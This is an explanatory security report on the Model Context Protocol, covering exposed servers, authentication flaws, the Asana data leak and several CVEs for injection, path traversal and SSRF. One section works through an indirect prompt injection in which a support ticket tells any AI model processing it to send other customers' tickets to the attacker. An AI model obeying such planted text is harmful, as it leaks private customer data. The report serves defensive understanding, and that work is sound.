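# Security of Website Data Opened to Chatbots Through the Model Context Protocol

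## How a chatbot reaches a website's private data

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. A company that adopts it can let a chatbot search its customer records, paid archive or internal documents during a conversation and use the results in its answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the protocol in November 2024. Before then, a developer connecting several chatbots to several databases had to write a separate connector for almost every pairing. With MCP, the owner of a database writes one program that any chatbot supporting the protocol can use.

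Anthropic's competitors quickly took up MCP, with OpenAI adopting it in March 2025 and Google announcing its support in April. Anthropic no longer governs MCP alone. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that houses open-source projects, formed the Agentic AI Foundation, and Anthropic contributed MCP as one of its three founding projects. The foundation's platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *AAIF’s First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026), who works at Amazon Web Services and chairs the foundation's governing board, counted 97 new gold and silver member companies by February.

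Download counts are an imprecise measure of how widely people use MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers, and calls this a fourfold increase within the year. A release announcement published the same day by Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, puts the figure at close to half a billion. However, an automated build system may download the same library many times a day, and the counts don't show whether the resulting programs provide access to private data. Two smaller figures are more relevant. Claude's directory of connectors lists over 950 MCP servers, and Austin Parker of Honeycomb, a company whose customers query data about their own software, reports in the release announcement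 that AI agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

### A publisher with an archive and a support desk

Suppose a trade publisher runs a website for the packaging industry. Anyone can read its news articles, but only paying subscribers may open its archive of twenty years of market reports. Anyone can also send a message through the contact form, and each message becomes a support ticket. The tickets hold names, email addresses and often invoices.

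The publisher sets up an MCP server, which is the program that offers a site's data and functions to AI applications. Its server offers three tools. A tool is a function that the model can ask to have called:

- `search_archive` takes a search phrase and returns passages from the market reports.
- `read_ticket` takes a ticket number and returns the text of that ticket.
- `post_reply` takes a ticket number and a message, and sends the message to whoever opened the ticket.

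Subscribers connect their own chatbots to search the archive, and the publisher's support staff use a chatbot to work through tickets. The first two tools only read data, while the third sends text outside the company.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a subscriber asks her chatbot what happened to cardboard prices in 2019. The chatbot is the host, which is the AI application a person uses. It contains the model and one or more MCP clients, each of which uses the protocol to communicate with one server.

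Before the model can use the archive, the host has to find out what the publisher offers, so the client sends the server a `tools/list` request. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The host combines the tools from all connected servers and makes them available to the model. Their descriptions enter the context window, the text the model works from at a given moment, which also includes instructions, the conversation and everything tools have returned. The model cannot see the code behind `search_archive`, so it has to rely on the publisher's description.

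Next the model picks a tool. A language model cannot open a network connection; it produces text. "Picking" means that it writes out, in a fixed format, the name of a tool and the arguments to use. The host intercepts this output, works out which server the tool belongs to, and passes the call to the right client. The client then sends a message like this one:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
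  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_archive",
    "arguments": { "query": "cardboard prices 2019" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The message uses JSON-RPC, a simple format for requesting that another program run a function. The client uses the `id` to match the reply to the request. Under `_meta`, it lists its protocol version and the optional features it supports (here none). Over the web, the client sends the message as the body of an ordinary HTTP request. It repeats the method and the tool's name in the headers so that a gateway in front of the server can route or block the call without opening the body.

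Nothing in the message identifies the subscriber. A client may add its own name and version, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the opening chapter of the specification, these details are self-reported and unverified, and servers should not base security decisions on them. If the server requires proof of who is asking, the client sends it in the HTTP headers, usually as an access token, a credential it obtains after the user logs in and consents. The specification recommends its authorization framework for servers on the web but does not require it, so a server can work without authorization.

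When the message arrives, the publisher's server turns the search phrase into a database query and formats the results as text. MCP does not govern these steps. The publisher decides how the server logs in to the database and how much the login can read, and a login that can read everything is the easiest to set up. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate all inputs, apply proper access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitize what they return. But programmers have to implement these measures, and a server without them sends and receives the same kinds of message as one that has them.

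The server's reply contains the same `id` as the request and the text of the passages it found. The host adds the passages to the conversation, and the model either writes its answer or requests another call, perhaps with a narrower search phrase. If a call fails, the host should normally give the model the error text so that it can correct the arguments and try again. Once the passages are in the conversation, a copy of part of the market report has left the publisher's systems for a context window on someone else's computers, and the publisher has no technical means of recalling it.

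The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) designed tools to be "model-controlled", which means that the model can find and invoke them on its own. The protocol's chapter on tools recommends that a human should always be able to refuse a call, and that the host show the user the inputs before sending them. Under a draft of the specification's introduction, hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this lowercase "must" has no formal force because the draft's convention gives such words force only in capital letters. The maintainers also acknowledge in the draft that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Whether a user sees a confirmation box therefore depends on who built the chatbot and how the user has set it up.

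### What else a server can offer, and where it runs

A server can offer resources and prompts as well as tools. Resources are data that the host attaches to a conversation, such as the contents of a file. Prompts are templates that the user chooses from a menu. The publisher might offer its list of industry codes as a resource and a "summarise this week's reports" template as a prompt. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the chapter on server features, separates the three by who controls them: the model decides when to use a tool, the application manages resources, and the user invokes prompts. This division is useful for security because it identifies who can stop a bad choice. However, text from any of the three can enter the same context window.

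Servers also differ in where they run. The publisher's server runs remotely, on the web, and typically serves many clients at once. A local server runs on the user's own machine, where the host starts it as a program and communicates with it directly, and it typically serves only that host. The Model Context Protocol guide gives the example of a server that reads the user's own files. Local servers take any credentials they need from their environment instead of using the protocol's login framework. A fault in the publisher's server can expose every subscriber's tickets, while a fault in a local server exposes only one person's machine, though possibly much of what is on it.

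A third arrangement, between these two, is Anthropic's MCP tunnels, offered as a research preview. They connect Claude to a server inside a company's private network without giving that server a public address. This keeps strangers on the web from reaching the publisher's server, but the tunnels do not make the text it returns any safer.

### What changed in July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the maintainers released version 2026-07-28 of the specification, which changed the path described above. Under the previous version, a client had to send an `initialize` message before calling a tool over the web, so that the two sides could agree on a protocol version and features. The server could then issue a session identifier, which every later request had to include. When the project published the release candidate, it explained that this tied the client to the machine that had issued the identifier,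 and that an operator with several machines had to keep a shared store of sessions (Model Context Protocol shows the same call taking two messages under the old version and one under the new).

The Model Context Protocol no longer has a handshake or a protocol-level session. Each request carries everything the server needs to process it, and the server must not infer anything from earlier requests, even those on the same connection. A client can send a `server/discover` request to find out in advance what a server supports. According to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026), every server must support this request, but clients don't have to send it.

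The motive was mostly practical, since any machine in a group can now answer any request, but the change also affects security in one way. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a half-filled shopping basket, now gives the model an explicit identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The identifier is therefore visible in the context window. The maintainers advise that servers with a login treat such a handle as "a name, not a capability". Knowing it should not grant access, and the server should check the caller's rights on each call. The publisher's ticket numbers raise the same issue. If `read_ticket` returns ticket 4182 to anyone who supplies that number, anyone who guesses the number can read the ticket.

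Older software will remain in use for some time. The Model Context Protocol's versioning rules distinguish between "modern" implementations, "legacy" ones that still use the handshake, and "dual-era" ones that support both. The redesign does not change the last step of the path, in which the data the server returns enters the context window alongside everything else there.

### NLWeb, WebMCP and the connector directories

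Most of the other systems a site owner will come across for opening a site to chatbots are forms of MCP or closely related to it. NLWeb, a Microsoft project from May 2025, lets people question a website in ordinary language. Each NLWeb site is also an MCP server, so chatbots can question it too. WebMCP, which engineers at Google and Microsoft proposed in 2025, lets a web page offer tools directly to an AI agent in the user's browser, without a separate server. The agent can act within the user's existing login. The large chatbots' own programmes also use MCP. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside MCP servers in September 2025, and the entries in Claude's connectors directory are MCP servers. An official extension, MCP Apps, lets a server supply small interactive pages that the host displays in the conversation. A directory listing changes how users find a publisher's server, but not the exchange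 of messages described above. WebMCP differs most from that exchange, but it also passes text from a web page to a model that can take actions.

### Who sees what

The AI provider is often one company that makes both the chatbot and the model. When different companies make them, as when a code editor uses another firm's model, both companies handle the text.

| Party | What it can see | What it can write |
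|---|---|---|
| Site owner (the publisher) | Its entire database, and each tool call that reaches its server | Articles, tool descriptions, tool results |
| User (a subscriber or a support employee) | The conversation, and as much of each tool call as the host displays | Questions and instructions to the chatbot |
| AI provider | The conversation, the tool descriptions and every result that enters the context window | The host's standing instructions to the model |
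| Outside attacker | The public website and, with a little searching, the server's address | Support tickets, through the public form, and requests to the server |

The publisher receives a search phrase but not the conversation behind it, so it has to guess the reason for the search. This is deliberate. One of the Model Context Protocol's design principles is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The full history stays with the host, which enforces these boundaries.

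The principle is a good one, but it concerns programs, and the host brings text from all of them together in the context window. If a support employee has connected the publisher's server and a server for her email, neither server can look into the other, but the model can read text from both. It can copy a passage from a ticket into an email, or from an email into `post_reply`. MCP has no rule against either, because people connect these tools to carry information from one to the next. The attacker's row in the table is therefore less reassuring than it looks. The attacker can see almost nothing, but can write a ticket, which will enter the same context window as the private data.

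### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Database programmers solved a similar problem long ago by sending commands and data through separate channels, so that the database treats a customer's surname as a surname whatever characters it contains. A language model has no separate channel for data, so the host joins its standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's question and the tool results into one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). The model computes each next token from the whole sequence.

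The host places markers around tool results, and developers train the model to give more weight to the user's request than to the contents of those results. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in a tool result, but it can still do so. The model processes the employee's request and the stranger's ticket in the same computation, so either can influence its output. No separate component checks, before the model produces each word, that the ticket's text can't influence it.

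Even with better markers, the same text can be an instruction or data, depending on what the user has asked the chatbot to do. Suppose a ticket reads, "Please send me a copy of my March invoice." If the employee has asked for a summary of the morning's tickets, this request is data, and the model should report it. If she has asked the chatbot to deal with the tickets, the model ought to act on it. A filter that removed every request would make the support desk useless, since tickets consist of requests. Whether a request is proper or an attack depends on whether the person who wrote it is entitled to what it asks for, which cannot be determined from the wording alone.

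Exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. In the indirect form, which concerns website data most, an attacker places instructions in content that a model will later read on somebody else's behalf. Suppose an outsider submits an ordinary complaint through the publisher's contact form and adds instructions telling any AI assistant that processes it to include other customers' tickets in the reply. When an employee later tells her chatbot to clear the queue, the host calls `read_ticket`, and the outsider's instructions enter the context window. If the model follows them, it calls `read_ticket` again for several other customers and then `post_reply`, which sends their details to the outsider. The publisher's logs might show only the employee's activity and no sign of a break-in. She has a valid login and is entitled to read all of those tickets, each message is well formed, and the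 server's code works as its programmers intended.

### Five leak routes

Data can leave the publisher's systems by five routes. First, a server may answer without checking who is asking, so anyone who finds its address can search the archive. Second, a flaw in a tool's code may let a specially crafted argument reach files or database tables the publisher never meant to expose. Third, weak authorization may let one customer's valid login open another customer's tickets, or may lead the server to use its own broad permissions for someone who lacks them. Fourth, in a prompt injection, instructions hidden in a ticket, an article or other content the model reads may cause it to send out data that its user is allowed to see. Fifth, if the user has connected another server to the same conversation as the publisher's, that server may extract the publisher's data if it is malicious, or if it is legitimate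 but someone has altered its tool descriptions.

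## Servers that answer without checking who is asking

The publisher built its server for chatbots, but any program can send it requests. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, training material from a company that makes security-testing software, describes an MCP server as a web API (an interface that programs use over the web) that "accepts requests from any client that can send them". A stranger can copy the `tools/call` message shown earlier and send it with a single typed command. Because the stranger isn't using a host, no model checks whether the request is reasonable and no confirmation box appears. Any protection for the archive has to be in the publisher's server or behind it.

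MCP servers are also easier for an attacker to exploit than ordinary web APIs, for three reasons that the cloud-security company Wiz gives in *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*. A `tools/list` request returns a list of all the server's tools. Every server uses the same messages, so an attacker can write one program and try it on all of them. Some servers also offer, as a tool, a language-model agent that can run commands, and an attacker may be able to prompt the agent to run harmful ones.

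### No authentication

In the simplest case, the server requires no login and uses its own credential to query the publisher's database for anyone who sends a request. The database returns the data because the query is well formed and comes from a program with a valid login. Wiz points out that this produces no failed logins or refused requests for a monitoring system to detect.

The first version of the protocol, in November 2024, had no login requirement for remote servers. In March 2025, the maintainers added a framework based on OAuth, a standard that lets users log in and grant a program limited access without giving it their passwords (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*). The framework is still optional.

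A server can prevent this by rejecting any request without a valid credential before it runs a tool. A tool that only searches the publisher's news articles doesn't need this check, because the articles are already public. Its database login should still be able to read only those articles, so that a later mistake in the tool's code can't expose the subscribers' archive.

### Authentication that fails open

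A login check has three possible outcomes: the credential is valid, it is invalid, or the check is inconclusive, perhaps because the request contains no credential, the login service is down or someone left a setting blank. Code that rejects only invalid credentials lets the inconclusive requests through, which security engineers call failing open. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), an independent researcher's study of live servers, reports that servers relying on a fixed token often had a predictable or blank one.

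Langflow, an open-source program for building AI agents, has a convenience setting called auto-login that was on by default. With it on, one address on the server gave an administrator's token to anyone who asked. The token was valid for 365 days, according to IBM's *Security Bulletin* on the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2026-9103 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports that earlier fixes had shortened the life of the tokens but still allowed anonymous callers to obtain one.

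IBM disclosed the remaining gap on 28 October 2026 as CVE-2026-93680, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. It affects versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. An attacker who obtains the administrator's session can list the tools that Langflow offers through MCP and then use a second flaw to run code on the server. Version 1.13.0 turns auto-login off by default, and IBM lists no workaround for people who cannot upgrade. Trent found no public confirmation of attacks as of early November, but notes that criminals had used an older missing-login flaw in Langflow in ransomware campaigns. stack.watch's *IBM Langflow OSS 1.0.0-1.11.1 Improper Auth RCE* (2026) lists a separate authentication flaw, published in August, that let a remote attacker run any workflow without an account.

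Code that fails closed rejects every request unless it has confirmed a credential. It also helps if the server refuses to start when it is open to a network and has no login configured. Someone trying out the software at home then has to choose the unsafe setting deliberately.

### Local servers reachable from the network

A program that accepts network connections has to specify the address it listens on. On 127.0.0.1 it receives messages only from the same machine, while on 0.0.0.0 it accepts them from every network the machine is connected to. A developer who expects to be the only user may see no need for a login, but if the program listens on 0.0.0.0, anyone who can reach it over those networks can use it too.

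Researchers at Akamai, a web infrastructure and security company, found the combination of 0.0.0.0 and no login in two well-known projects. They had used an automated, AI-supported tool to review about 300 official MCP servers, looking at how each one handled logins, permissions and commands to the system behind it. They reported vulnerabilities in three. (The third case, an SQL injection in Apache Doris MCP, is a flaw in tool code.)

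StarTree built an MCP server for Apache Pinot, a database for analysing large streams of data as they arrive. When operators ran this server over HTTP, anyone who could reach it could query the database. The server checked only that a query began with `SELECT`, the command for reading data, so a stranger could read any table. The flaw, CVE-2026-49257, has the maximum severity score of 10.0. Akamai contacted StarTree on 30 September 2025, and two weeks later StarTree added OAuth, which operators have to enable.

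CVE-2026-9680, a flaw in Alibaba's MCP server for its managed database service, RDS, exposes less. One component lets anyone search descriptions of the databases without logging in, which can reveal the names and structure of tables but not the records in them. An attacker could still use this information to plan a further attack. Alibaba classified the report as "not applicable" and decided not to fix the flaw, which affects all versions, so operators have to block outside access with a firewall or add a login themselves.

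Akamai calls the three servers representative of a broader problem but does not say how many of the 300 lacked a login. Its review therefore shows that popular projects can have this fault, but not how common it is.

Even a server that listens only at 127.0.0.1 may be open to outsiders, because the user's web browser runs on the same machine. Pluto Security's *Vicious Circle* describes this problem in the MCP server of CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software. The server did not check the `Host` and `Origin` headers, which name the site a request is addressed to and the site it comes from. Attackers can exploit this through DNS rebinding, in which they make a web address they own point to the visitor's machine. The browser still treats the address as the attacker's site, so the page can send requests to the local server, which carries them out with its stored CircleCI credential.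 CircleCI's instructions also recommended a quick deployment with no login.

A local server should listen on 127.0.0.1 unless other machines need it, reject requests with an unexpected `Host` or `Origin` header, and require a token even from programs on the same computer. The host application can also start the server as a program and exchange messages with it directly, which leaves no network address to attack.

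### Tools hidden from the list but still callable

The publisher might try to reserve `post_reply` for its support staff by leaving it out of the tool list that subscribers receive. A subscriber's chatbot won't find the tool, but a subscriber who knows or guesses its name can still send a `tools/call` request for it. If the server checks the caller's role only when it compiles the list, the call succeeds.

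Obot, a gateway that connects a company's employees to its MCP servers, had the same fault at the level of whole servers. Administrators could place a server in a registry meant only for certain groups, but any logged-in user who had the server's ID could still connect to it and call its tools, according to an advisory in GitLab's vulnerability database. Version 0.21.1 fixed this.

The server has to make the same permission check for the list of tools and for each call. A checklist from MCP DevSummit Mumbai, a developers' conference, recommends filtering the list by role, checking the caller's right to each object a tool opens, and testing every tool with at least two accounts. Some of those tests must attempt calls that should fail, such as a subscriber calling `post_reply`, because developers who test only permitted calls won't discover a missing restriction.

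### Test servers that later receive real data

A server can also become unsafe without any change to its code. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency describes a simple weather server that a developer deploys without restrictions and someone later reuses to handle sensitive data, such as information about users at a given location. The publisher could make the same mistake by building `search_archive` on a few sample reports and then connecting it to the live archive. Because the address and the code stay the same, nothing obvious prompts anyone to check whether the server now needs a login.

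The NSA recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data and keeping those that handle private data apart. One way to do this is to give test servers a database credential that cannot open live data. Anyone who wants to connect a test server to live data then has to request a new credential, and the person who issues it can check that the server requires a login.

### What internet-wide scans found

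Researchers use search engines such as Shodan, FOFA and Censys to look for exposed MCP servers. These engines contact addresses across the internet and record the responses. Researchers search the records for traces of the protocol, send an opening MCP message to each candidate and keep the ones that reply correctly. *Exposing the Unseen* (Goldberg) reports that an early scan for the security company Knostic found 1,862 servers. The team checked 119 of them by hand, and all of them listed their tools without requiring a login. SiliconANGLE (December 2025) reported that another security company, Bitsight, had found roughly 1,000 servers with no authorization.

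Later scans found many more. The search-engine company Censys describes its April 2026 scan in *MCP Servers on the Internet*. The table compares that scan with the work of Padilla, Wiz, and Zhou and colleagues.

| Study | Date | Servers found | Open without a login | Did the researchers call tools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 services at 8,758 IP addresses | No share given; the scan covers servers that answered strangers | No |
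| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | 40.55% | They examined a random selection of open servers |
| Padilla | 15–24 July 2026 | 640 over four runs | 106 of 464 in the third run (23%) | Yes, with test inputs, on 414 servers |
| Wiz | Undated | Not given | About 70% listed their tools; about 42% returned real data | Yes, except tools that change or delete data |

The best-documented figure is 40.55%, the share of servers that required no authentication. Zhou and colleagues started with 28,715 candidates and confirmed 7,973 as live MCP servers. Two researchers then checked a random sample of 100 and found one that was not an MCP server. Of the servers that did require authentication, about half used OAuth and half used a fixed token or API key, which is a long-lived password for programs.

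Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the 414 tested servers lacked OAuth, but some of these servers required a fixed token or key. The 23% in the table is the share of servers whose tools a caller could use with no credential. Padilla had excluded servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error, so the sample overrepresented open servers.

An open server is a serious problem only if it exposes something private. Censys sorted the servers by the names of their tools and counted 1,056 services offering direct database queries, 145 handling email and other messages, 43 handling customer and sales records, and 27 tracking support tickets. Censys never called a tool, so it can't say how many of these services work or hold real data. One server seemed to offer a company's production database settings and API keys, but Censys concluded it was probably a decoy for attackers or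 a test with invented data.

Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at some of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations, but one belonged to a company's customer-management system. Its owner had meant it for internal use and mistakenly left out the login, so anyone could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

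Wiz estimates that about 10% of exposed servers lead to a sensitive system. One server gave an anonymous caller the retirement-account balance of a named person, and another opened an internal issue tracker containing security cases and credentials. Wiz sells cloud security and does not say how many servers or customers it examined, so the 10% is hard to check. The estimate fits the finding of Zhou and colleagues that most open servers hold nothing sensitive and a few expose real records.

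All these counts go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 did not respond three days later. Padilla concludes that many deployments are short-lived, although a server that had started blocking the scanner would look the same. Censys began collecting data on servers on 24 April and had found more than 21,000 by 6 May, but some of the increase came from its scanner reaching more of the internet.

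The scans also differ on how old the software is. Wiz partly blames outdated servers for the missing logins, because nearly all the servers it found used the protocol's first version. Censys found the March 2025 version on 89.4% of services. Under the old handshake, a server normally accepted whichever version the client proposed, so each scan may have simply recorded the version it proposed. Authentication remained optional in the March 2025 version, so upgrading would not have added a login to an open server.

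An anonymous scan cannot show whether a server with a login keeps its customers' data separate. Asana's server failed to keep customers' data separate in 2025.

### Asana's exposure of data between customers

Asana sells software that companies use to manage tasks and projects. Its customers share the same service, so the software has to keep each organisation's data separate. On 1 May 2025 Asana released an MCP server that let products such as ChatGPT and Copilot query this data. Because of a bug, users could receive data from other organisations that used the MCP server.

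The security company UpGuard compiled a timeline that quotes Asana's statement. The bug appears to have been there from the first release. Asana discovered it on 4 June, after about five weeks, then took the server offline and fixed the code. It notified customers on 16 June. Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025) adds that the server was back online on 17 June, according to Asana's status update.

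Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). The exposed data could include task details, project and team information, comments and uploaded files, but only what the MCP user had permission to see. No outside attacker was involved. Mashable wrote at the time that it was unclear whether a major breach had occurred.

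A customer would have found it hard to tell whether its data had leaked, because the evidence would be in another company's chatbot conversations, which the customer could not read. Asana asked customers to search their MCP logs and AI-generated text for data that was not theirs and to report any they found. SANS NewsBites (2025), a security newsletter, gave the same advice. Asana also sent customers a form to request a list of their users whose data others might have read.

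Asana described the cause only as a bug in its code. *Asana AI Incident*, an analysis by the security vendor Adversa AI, claims that the server reused stored answers without checking again which organisation was asking. This would explain the symptoms.

Whatever the exact cause, the server should take the customer's identity from the verified token, never from an argument the caller supplies, and restrict every database query to that customer. The database can enforce this restriction itself, returning nothing if a programmer leaves it out of a query. Lyons (2025), writing in The Register, quotes further advice from UpGuard to limit what AI systems can access and to log everything, especially the queries models generate. Developers should also test with accounts from two organisations making requests at the same time, because a test with only one customer cannot reveal leaks between customers.

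Attackers have since exploited a similar flaw in Langflow. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) explains that a logged-in user could run another user's workflow by supplying its ID, because the server never checked who owned it. Such workflows often contain API keys and database passwords, which the attackers tried to extract. The security company Sysdig first saw the attacks on 25 June 2026. The flaw is in Langflow's general web interface, not its MCP endpoints, but the ticket numbers passed to `read_ticket` carry the same risk. Isolating each customer's code on a hosted service does not prevent this attack, because the service itself runs the victim's workflow with the victim's credentials. Langflow added the missing ownership check in version 1.9.2.

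### How a shared cache can repeat the fault

A cache stores each answer under a key so that a program doesn't have to fetch it again, and returns the stored copy when a later request produces the same key. If the key doesn't identify the user, the cache can return one user's answer to another.

Suppose the publisher rents its support desk from a provider that also serves a bookshop, and each company has a ticket number 4182. The provider's MCP server caches the publisher's ticket under the key `ticket:4182`. When a bookshop employee asks for her own ticket 4182, the server finds that key and gives her the publisher's ticket. Her login is valid, and the database's restrictions don't apply because the request never reaches the database. Adding the company to the key, as in `publisher:ticket:4182`, prevents the mix-up between companies. If employees of the same company have different permissions,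 the key also needs the user's identity.

IBM reports a fault of this kind in Langflow, whose component for MCP tools separated cache keys poorly. This could allow a logged-in attacker to reach another user's MCP server context (CVE-2026-12763). Langflow fixed the fault in version 1.11.3. Its severity score was 4.2, far below that of the auto-login flaw, because an attacker needed an account and the attack was difficult to carry out.

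Version 2026-07-28 of the specification added two fields that control how a client may cache an answer. `ttlMs` gives the time in milliseconds for which the answer stays fresh, and `cacheScope` indicates whether it can safely be shared between users. They are modelled on Cache-Control, the header websites use to give browsers similar instructions. A publisher can mark its tool list as shareable if every subscriber sees the same tools, but must not do so if the list depends on the user's role, because a subscriber might then receive the list meant for support staff.

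The fields help only if the server sets them correctly and the client obeys them. A server that marks a private document as shareable risks the same kind of leak as Asana's. If `ttlMs` is long, a former subscriber's client may keep using a stored report after the publisher cancels the subscription, until the time runs out. Private answers should therefore have a short lifetime and a scope limited to one user. The server should also check the caller's current permissions before it returns a stored copy from its own cache.

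The two fields apply to lists and resources, but not to the results of tool calls. The publisher's server returns both its tickets and its archive through tool calls, so a developer who caches those results has to keep each customer's data separate without protocol support.

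## Flaws in the code behind the tools

A login check controls who may call the publisher's tools, but not what text they send. `search_archive` puts the caller's search phrase into a database query. Other tools put their arguments into a file path, a web address or a system command. If the code does this carelessly, the caller's text can change what the query or command does. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls these flaws "taint-style" because tainted text from outside travels through the program to a function that can do damage.

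Web developers know these flaws well from forms and search boxes. With MCP, however, the model writes the tool's arguments after reading everything in its context window, so an outsider can influence them through a support ticket. The tool's schema offers little protection, because it may only require a string, which can contain almost anything.

In *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, an individual proposal to the body that sets internet standards, Syed (2026) writes that host developers tend to assume the server limits what its tools can do, while server developers tend to assume the host has vetted the arguments. Syed concludes that servers must treat every argument as untrusted. His claim that MCP has no binding security requirements is overstated, because the specification requires servers to validate all inputs.

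### SQL injection

If the publisher's code builds a query by pasting the search phrase between two quotation marks, and the phrase contains a quotation mark, the database may treat the rest of the phrase as part of the command. This is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language of database queries. The usual remedy is a parameterized query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the value separately.

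The MCP server for Apache Doris, a database for dashboards and reports, had an SQL injection flaw despite several layers of security. According to Akamai, the server verified each user's token, assigned the user one of four clearance levels and ran queries through a validator. The function that executed queries also took the name of the database, `db_name`, as an argument. The server did not check `db_name` before adding it to the front of the query.

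The validator examined only the first part of the combined text, so an attacker could put SQL commands in the database name and get them past the validator by opening with harmless text. Anyone who gained access to a connected client could run arbitrary commands on the database. Akamai reported the flaw, CVE-2025-66335, to Apache on 27 November 2025, and Apache issued a patch on 30 December. The flaw affects version 0.6 and earlier.

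A placeholder can normally hold a value but not a database name, so `db_name` needs a different fix. The server can check it against a fixed list of databases the caller may use and reject anything else. A read-only database login would limit the damage if this check failed. Requiring a login to the server does not replace either measure. The Apache Pinot server now offers a login, but Akamai reports that its code still has an SQL injection flaw.

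### Path traversal

In a file path, two dots mean "the folder above this one". If a server adds a caller's text to the path of a public folder, the caller can use these dots to read files outside that folder. Security researchers Aonan Guan and Lei Wang found such a flaw in Microsoft's NLWeb on 28 May 2025, days after its launch.

ITPro's *Microsoft patched a critical vulnerability in its NLWeb AI search tool* (2025) quotes Guan as saying that any remote user could read sensitive files with "a simple, malformed URL". The code cleaned up the requested path with a function that tidies separators but doesn't keep the path inside a folder. According to Neowin's *Researcher exposes Microsoft's flawed code that lets attackers access files* (2025), Guan tried this on his own test server and retrieved the computer's list of user accounts and the project's `.env` file, where developers keep secrets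 such as API keys. The flaw was in the part of NLWeb that serves ordinary files, so an attacker didn't need a model to exploit it.

Microsoft's fix rejects paths containing two dots, allows only certain file types, and works out the full path to confirm that the file is in an approved folder. The last check matters most, because attackers can often disguise the dots. The file type check also helps, because the old code allowed access to the home directory of the account running the server, which may well contain a file of secrets.

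The two outlets disagree on when Microsoft fixed the flaw. ITPro gives 30 June, while Neowin says it was fixed two days after the report. Microsoft told Guan on 1 July that it would not issue a CVE number. A company that looks for outdated software by checking the public CVE catalogue may therefore not learn that its copy is vulnerable.

The same flaw can occur inside an MCP tool. In lanhu-mcp, a server for managing project messages, one tool accepts a web address, extracts a project number from it and uses that in a file path. Sun and colleagues found that the code did not check whether the extracted value was a number. Accepting only digits would have prevented the flaw.

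### Tools that fetch web addresses

The publisher might add a tool that opens links customers put in their tickets. The publisher's server is inside the company's network, so it can reach addresses that an outsider cannot, such as an internal staff page. If an outsider gets the tool to fetch one of these addresses, an attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF), the server may return the page to the chatbot. The metadata service at 169.254.169.254 is an especially valuable target on a cloud server because it can supply the server's cloud credentials.

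By October 2026, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had fixed flaws of this kind in their MCP servers, according to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026). Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who wrote the standards proposal mentioned above, reported the flaws in all five.

The best-documented case is Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which includes tools that send requests to a web service. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the Toolbox cleaned the caller's input but followed redirects without restriction and did not check the address they led to. A caller could therefore send the Toolbox to another address by supplying a path that the web service redirected. The flaw affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, and OSV's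 *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) gives it a severity score of 8.0. Google added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and a guard against DNS rebinding, and its advisory credits Mohiuddin.

Mohiuddin is the main source for the details of the other fixes. He says that JPMorgan's server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched pages, only one of which checked the address against a list of approved sites. The other fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan introduced this flaw when it adapted the server from an Amazon project, which never fetched addresses supplied by callers. Weaviate fixed its flaw by restricting one module to Google's own addresses. Mohiuddin also says that five US federal MCP servers still have unresolved findings.

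Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams sharing no code would make this mistake independently, and he takes the five cases as confirmation. The cases suggest that the mistake is easy to make, but estimating how common it is would require knowing how many servers he examined and found safe.

A tool that needs only a few websites can be secured with a list of approved ones. A tool that has to open arbitrary links is harder to secure. The server must look up the numeric address behind a name and reject private ones, but an attacker can use DNS rebinding to change the address after the check. Syed therefore wants servers to check the address when they connect, and again for every redirect. A filter on the server's outgoing traffic provides a second barrier if the check fails.

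### Forged requests during login discovery

A malicious server can also use SSRF against the client. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes the risk, which arises when a client first contacts a server that requires a login and has to find out where the user can log in. The server refuses the first request and gives the client the web address of a document about its login arrangements. The client fetches that document, which names one or more authorization servers, and then fetches another with the addresses for obtaining tokens.

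A malicious server can supply an internal address at any of these steps. If the client runs on the user's laptop, the client's request can reach other programs on it or devices on the home network. If an AI provider or an employer runs the client in a data centre, the request comes from inside that organisation's network and may reach its cloud credentials. The attacker may receive some of the response through error messages or later steps of the login.

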